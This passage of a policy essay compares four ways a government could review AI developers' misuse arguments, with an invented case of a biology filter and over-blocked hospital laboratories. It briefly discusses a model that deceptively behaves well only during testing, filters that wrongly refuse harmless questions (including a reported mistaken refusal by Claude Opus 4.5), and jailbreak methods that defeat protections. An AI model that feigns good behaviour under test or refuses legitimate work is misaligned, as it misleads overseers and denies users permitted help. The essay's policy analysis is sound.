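Unlike the nuclear industry, Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing a system from harming the outside world, and security as protecting the system itself from attackers. By their definitions, misuse belongs to both fields, because someone first defeats the model's protections (a security failure) and then uses the model to harm other people (a safety failure).

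Researchers found that AI safety and AI security had grown apart as fields. A US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defending against adversaries, which the military funded separately. In one developer's technical report on its models, "safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times. Word counts are a crude test, but the researchers also gave a stronger example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing the risks of medical devices, yet it had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered hackers.

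Qi and colleagues want every review to cover both safety and security explicitly. They do not argue that one agency must conduct the whole review, or compare the results of joint and separate reviews. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) takes a similar position. It treats safety and security as distinct disciplines but recommends a single framework for managing risk, with mixed teams and tests for both accidental failures and weaknesses an attacker could use.

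*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about bringing national security into safety decisions. Drawing on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power, it argues that AI policy never settled how much risk the public should accept, and that supporters of rapid development filled the gap with talk of an arms race, which led to lower safety standards. The argument is about standards rather than who should apply them, but a security agency that feared falling behind a rival country might accept a risk of accidents that a safety regulator would reject.

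### How a published misuse argument depends on both

Clymer and colleagues give a detailed example of how a misuse argument might work. The developer estimates how many people a year will attempt a particular kind of attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much harm a successful attack would do, then multiplies the three to get the expected annual harm. The developer then compares the expected harm with and without the model.

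The calculation treats the protections as time an attacker loses. If a novice needs 100 hours of help from the model and another 50 to get past its filters, the attempt takes 150 hours, and some people will give up. The table uses invented figures and assumes ten attempts a year, each of which would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
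|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | |
| Model without protections | 1 in 50 | 200 | 190 |
| Model with protections | 1 in 400 | 25 | 15 |

The developer may release the model only if the estimated risk is below a limit set in advance. It keeps testing after the release, updates the protections every 24 hours and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit after somebody published a method that defeated all the protections, so a correction within a month would have been fast enough. But the simulation assumed that the published method would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. The researchers say that their approach would be hard to use for attacks that take only a few days.

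Although the argument is about misuse, two of its claims need experts other than misuse specialists. One is that people outside the company are unlikely to remove the protections, for instance by stealing the model, which network security specialists would need to assess.

The other is that the model behaves in tests as it will with customers. A model that deceptively behaved well only during tests could make the protections look stronger than they were. Clymer and colleagues dismiss this danger partly because models did not seem able to sustain such deception throughout safety testing. That judgement applied to the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to check it again for each stronger model. The people best able to check it are those who study how AI systems go wrong without anyone misusing them, which is a safety question. If a government gave the misuse argument to a security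 agency and left accidents to another body, the agency could approve every calculation in the table without knowing whether the test results behind them reflected how the model would behave in use.

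## Who should review an AI misuse argument: four arrangements compared

Splitting the review between a security agency and another body is only one option. A government could organise it in at least four ways:

- **Single regulator.** One AI regulator judges both accidents and misuse. Some of its staff form a unit with security clearances, which examines the restricted evidence.
- **Split review.** A security agency judges the misuse argument and another body judges the risk of accidents. A company needs approval from both.
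- **Threat description.** A safety body judges both kinds of risk. Security agencies tell it what kind of attacker to assume, but they do not judge the company's argument.
- **Private auditors.** The company hires licensed auditors, some of them with clearances, and may release the model if they approve. The government steps in only in an emergency.

Real proposals often mix these arrangements. For example, under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, private organisations would test a model, but the company would still need government approval to release it, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

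### A single regulator with a cleared unit

The argument for a single regulator is that it can weigh both sides of a decision:

1. Reviewers need restricted information to judge whether some protections are strong enough.
2. They need to hear from doctors, researchers and other users to judge whether the protections block too much.
3. Stronger protections often block more harmless requests, so somebody has to weigh the two.
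4. A regulator with a cleared unit can gather both kinds of information and make one decision.

Anthropic's biology filter is a good example of the third step.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this arrangement. Hashim and colleagues report that its government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or released it, and models would have to meet government standards. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors' announcement does not mention a cleared unit, but the evaluators would need one to use the NSA's findings.

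Advocacy groups want something similar. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government, not by companies. These groups do not sell models, but a slow review would not hurt them either.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a cleared unit may not tell the rest of the regulator what it knows, as happened with the borrowed ID card in Japan. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by requiring prompt reporting from the start, as Japan's regulator later did, and by making sure that its leaders hold clearances. However, the reporting rule works only if the unit's staff recognise which evidence matters to their colleagues.

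A new regulator also takes time to build, but the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt in an emergency almost immediately.

### A security agency for misuse and another body for accidents

Supporters of a split review can start from expertise:

1. A misuse argument is about attackers, and security agencies know more about attackers than other officials do.
2. Secrets are safer when fewer people hold them.
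3. An agency that works only on security will not neglect misuse while it deals with accidents.
4. A security agency should therefore judge misuse and leave accidents to another body.

The first step is more convincing for hacking than for biology. The NSA has expert hackers, but many of the government's pathogen experts work in health agencies and national laboratories. A misuse argument also includes claims that aren't about attackers, such as the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers.

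Each of the three main bills in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead of dividing the work like this. The closest American example is the NSA's role in judging models' hacking ability under the 2026 executive order. That arrangement suits an administration that wants quick decisions without a new law.

The main danger of a split review is that the security agency would tend to demand protections that are too strict, because people would blame it if someone used a model to make a weapon, but probably not if a hospital lost a useful tool.

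A government could reduce this danger by giving the other body a formal right to object, like the one Congress gave the FAA in 2001 over TSA measures. But the other body would have to see enough of the security agency's reasons to argue against them.

### A safety body that works from a threat description

A safety body might not need to see much intelligence:

1. To test a company's protections, reviewers need to know what attackers can do, but not how the government found out.
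2. Security agencies can describe the attackers without revealing their sources.
3. A safety body can test the protections against that description and also consider their side effects.
4. It can therefore make the whole decision with only a few cleared staff.

Guards at American nuclear plants already work this way. They prepare for the design basis threat without reading the intelligence reports behind it.

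The June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act was partly based on the same idea. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have decided how much risk was acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. Private organisations would have done the testing.

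A safety body cannot easily tell what the security agencies' description of the threat leaves out. Suppose the agencies tell it to assume a novice with $30,000 and six months. If they omit a laboratory step because it is too sensitive, the safety body will not test whether the model helps with that step.

The agencies could avoid this by running the sensitive test themselves and reporting only whether the protections passed. If the protections failed, the safety body would know that something was wrong, but not what. It would have to trust the agencies about one test, which is a much smaller concession than letting them judge the whole argument.

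### Private auditors, some of them cleared

Supporters of private auditors make a practical argument:

1. Testing AI models takes skills that specialist firms have and the government often lacks.
2. Competing firms can improve their methods faster than officials can rewrite regulations.
3. The government can revoke the licence of a firm that does poor work.
4. Licensed firms can therefore review more models, and review them better, than a government body could.

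The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* stresses the expertise and capacity of private specialists. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the bill for licensing competing organisations and letting the government revoke their licences. But revoking a licence works only after someone has discovered the poor work, which may be too late in the case of biological weapons.

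Some auditors support the idea but want stricter rules. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. An assessor could therefore review controls it had helped design, or accept a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties and face independent quality checks. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful firms from competitors who undercut them. Both auditors' firms might profit from stricter rules, but Desai's criticism of the accord is sound.

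Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they review pay them. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator could still lose future work over a harsh report, because the company can hire a gentler firm the next year. Anthropic would be one of the companies under review, and Hashim thought the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

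A body other than the developer could choose and pay the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding. If that body collected fees from every developer and assigned the auditors, an auditor would not lose business by failing a model. This would remove most of the conflict of interest, though auditors might still hope to win other work from the same companies.

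What an auditor is asked to check also matters. The FRONTIER Act would have an auditor certify that a company had followed its own safety plan, and a licensed verifier judge whether the plan was good enough. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had run every test in its plan even if the plan omitted the most dangerous kind of request.

There may also be no profession ready to do the review. Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois law requires an audit of AI developers by a profession that does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework for depending on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet.

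### An invented case: a filter and 200 hospital laboratories

The company, events and figures in this example are invented. A company wants to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon if its protections were off. The company argues that its filter stops novices from getting that help. The model can be released only if the filter stops at least 95% of dangerous requests of every kind.

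In the company's own test, the filter stopped 98% of dangerous requests. Government scientists then tested it on questions about one laboratory step that the company had left out of its test, and it stopped only 70%. They classified the result because an attacker would learn from it what to ask about.

The single regulator would catch the problem if its cleared unit passed the result on. The security agency would catch it in a split review. A safety body would see only the 98% figure unless the security agencies told it the filter had failed one of their tests. Private auditors would approve the model unless the government let a cleared auditor see the result, and the government might decide that the auditor had no need to know.

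Even if officials knew about the result, they might not be able to stop a release that the auditors had approved. Anthropic's draft would let them do so only if the release posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and the risk from a weak filter might not meet that test.

Suppose the company fixes the filter and releases the model. Three months later, someone publishes a way to disguise dangerous questions as routine hospital work. The company tightens the filter within a day, and the tighter filter starts blocking real hospitals.

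About 200 hospital laboratories each ask the model 50 questions a day. The filter used to block 1% of these questions and now blocks 30%, so the number blocked across all the laboratories has risen from 100 a day to 3,000. If each extra blocked question takes up 20 minutes of a technician's time, each laboratory loses nearly five hours of work a day, and some patients wait longer for their results.

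The company could verify which customers are hospitals and give them a looser filter, except for questions close to the restricted step. Whoever writes that exception has to understand both the restricted step and the questions hospitals ask.

| Arrangement | Who knows the restricted step | Who hears from the hospitals | Who can object to the filter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | The cleared unit | The regulator's other staff | Hospitals and the regulator's own staff | The head of the regulator |
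| Split review | The security agency | The body that reviews accidents | That body, if the law gives it a right to object | The security agency, or a minister if the two disagree |
| Threat description | The security agencies | The safety body | Hospitals; the agencies can also warn against loosening it | The safety body |
| Private auditors | A cleared auditor, if the government allows it | The company | The auditor, by withdrawing approval | The company |

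The head of a single regulator could bring the two groups of staff together and have an answer in days. A safety body could do almost as well by drafting the exception and asking the security agencies to cross out anything dangerous. The agencies would not have to explain their deletions.

In a split review, the accident reviewers and the security agency might argue for weeks. The reviewers would ask for a looser filter, and the agency could refuse without giving its reasons, so the reviewers would not know enough to suggest a better exception.

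With private auditors, the company would hear the complaints first and want to keep its customers. It might act quickly, but it could also loosen the filter too much. An auditor hired to look for catastrophic risks might see the tightened filter as an improvement and never ask about hospitals.

The case favours a single regulator because the answer depends on combining two kinds of information. If the main danger were a president pressing officials to approve a favoured company's model, splitting the review between two regulators would look better, because both would have to give in.

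### Who describes the attacker?

Reviewers in all four arrangements have to make an assumption about what an attacker can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added protections to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and materials and carry out complex procedures. A reviewer who agrees with those experts may accept a weak filter that another reviewer would reject, so the government should say which assumption to use.

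*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly write and publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would set the protections required at each level, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle pathogens. Including the health agencies makes sense because they know about both pathogens and hospitals.

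Reviewers also need a description of the attacker, because a hazard level describes only the model. The agencies could publish the assumed attacker's budget, time and training, and keep the most sensitive details in a restricted annex, much as the NRC publishes only part of the design basis threat.

### Who reviews changes?

AI companies update their protections too often for an outside reviewer to approve every change first, and a company may need to block a new attack within hours.

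The company could run a quick check itself, as American nuclear plants do before making a change. In the invented case, a test with 100 ordinary hospital questions would have produced about 30 refusals instead of one. Such tests take little effort. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, gave four AI models 73 harmless science and technology questions, written as a novice might ask them, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 apparently refused some of them by mistake.

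The outside reviewer could then concentrate on larger changes. One possible rule has three parts:

- The company tests every change against both known attacks and harmless questions from important users, and keeps the results.
- It tells the reviewer within two days if a change at least doubles the share of harmless questions that the filter blocks.
- An urgent change can take effect at once, but it expires after two weeks unless the reviewer agrees to keep it or the company shows that removing it would be dangerous.

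The exact limits would need testing. Clymer and colleagues admit that the one-month deadline for corrections in their example is arbitrary, and that a company should work out how long it needs.

The reviewer would also need records written when the company makes its decisions. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without such records and independent verification. If the company waits until hospitals complain to write down why it tightened the filter, the reviewer can't tell whether anyone considered hospitals before the change.

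### What should the public be told?

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have required companies to publish a report on each new model. Companies could have redacted the report to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Nearly everything in a misuse argument describes a way to prevent risk, so a company could have redacted most of the argument and still complied.

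A law could instead list what a company or reviewer must always publish:

- the general type of attacker the reviewers assumed
- the decision and any conditions
- whether the decision depended on restricted evidence
- whether any reviewer disagreed
- how often the protections block harmless requests
- how much text is missing, and the reason for each redaction

For the invented model, the summary could say that the filter failed one restricted test before release and passed it after a change. An attacker would learn very little from that, but a member of Congress would know what to ask about in a closed briefing.

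The review procedure should be public too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies saw the White House's secret testing framework in advance, but open-source developers were largely left out. A company that knows the procedure can prepare for it, so secrecy gives the largest firms an advantage unrelated to safety.

### How can outside experts get access and appeal?

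At Catawba, the NRC's staff decided what the other side's expert needed to know, and the commissioners required the information to be "indispensable". An AI regulator could avoid both problems with the following procedure:

1. The government clears a group of outside experts in advance, including biologists and people who run hospital laboratories. Universities and professional bodies nominate some of them, so that officials cannot choose only people who agree with them.
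2. An expert asks for particular evidence and explains how it could affect the review.
3. An official who has no part in the decision about the model rules on the request within ten days. The test is whether the evidence would probably help the expert find a mistake.
4. If the official refuses, the expert receives written reasons and can appeal to a judge with a clearance. The judge can order the government to release part of the evidence or let the expert read it in a secure room.

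As at Catawba, a few more cleared readers would add little to the risk of a leak if hundreds of people already know the secrets.

Without a formal appeal, outsiders may have to go to court. Federal agencies already face a lawsuit over the undisclosed testing framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Court cases can be slow; the dispute over the Diablo Canyon fuel store lasted most of a decade, and an AI company would replace its model many times in that period.

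### When the security agency wants the capability for itself

The NSA breaks codes, so it could use a model that is good at finding weaknesses in them, and this could bias its judgement in either direction. It might delay a model's release to keep an advantage over other countries, or say nothing about a weakness the model had found because its own staff were exploiting it. The NSA warned the public about cryptography in December 2026, but outsiders cannot see any cases in which it stayed silent.

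One remedy is to have federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, as Liu proposed in a plan for the Federation of American Scientists. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Department of Defense.

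Those contracts are also a weakness, because the centres already work with the agencies responsible for the classified tests. Under Liu's plan, cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would therefore be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA.

A government could go further by letting the NSA delay a release but not block it permanently. The agency might, for example, get 30 days if it gave written reasons to a cleared official outside the defence and intelligence agencies, who would then decide. A second cleared reviewer with no use for the capability, such as a health agency for biology, would examine the same evidence. It should also design some of its own tests, because two reviewers who rely on the same classified test can miss the same weakness.
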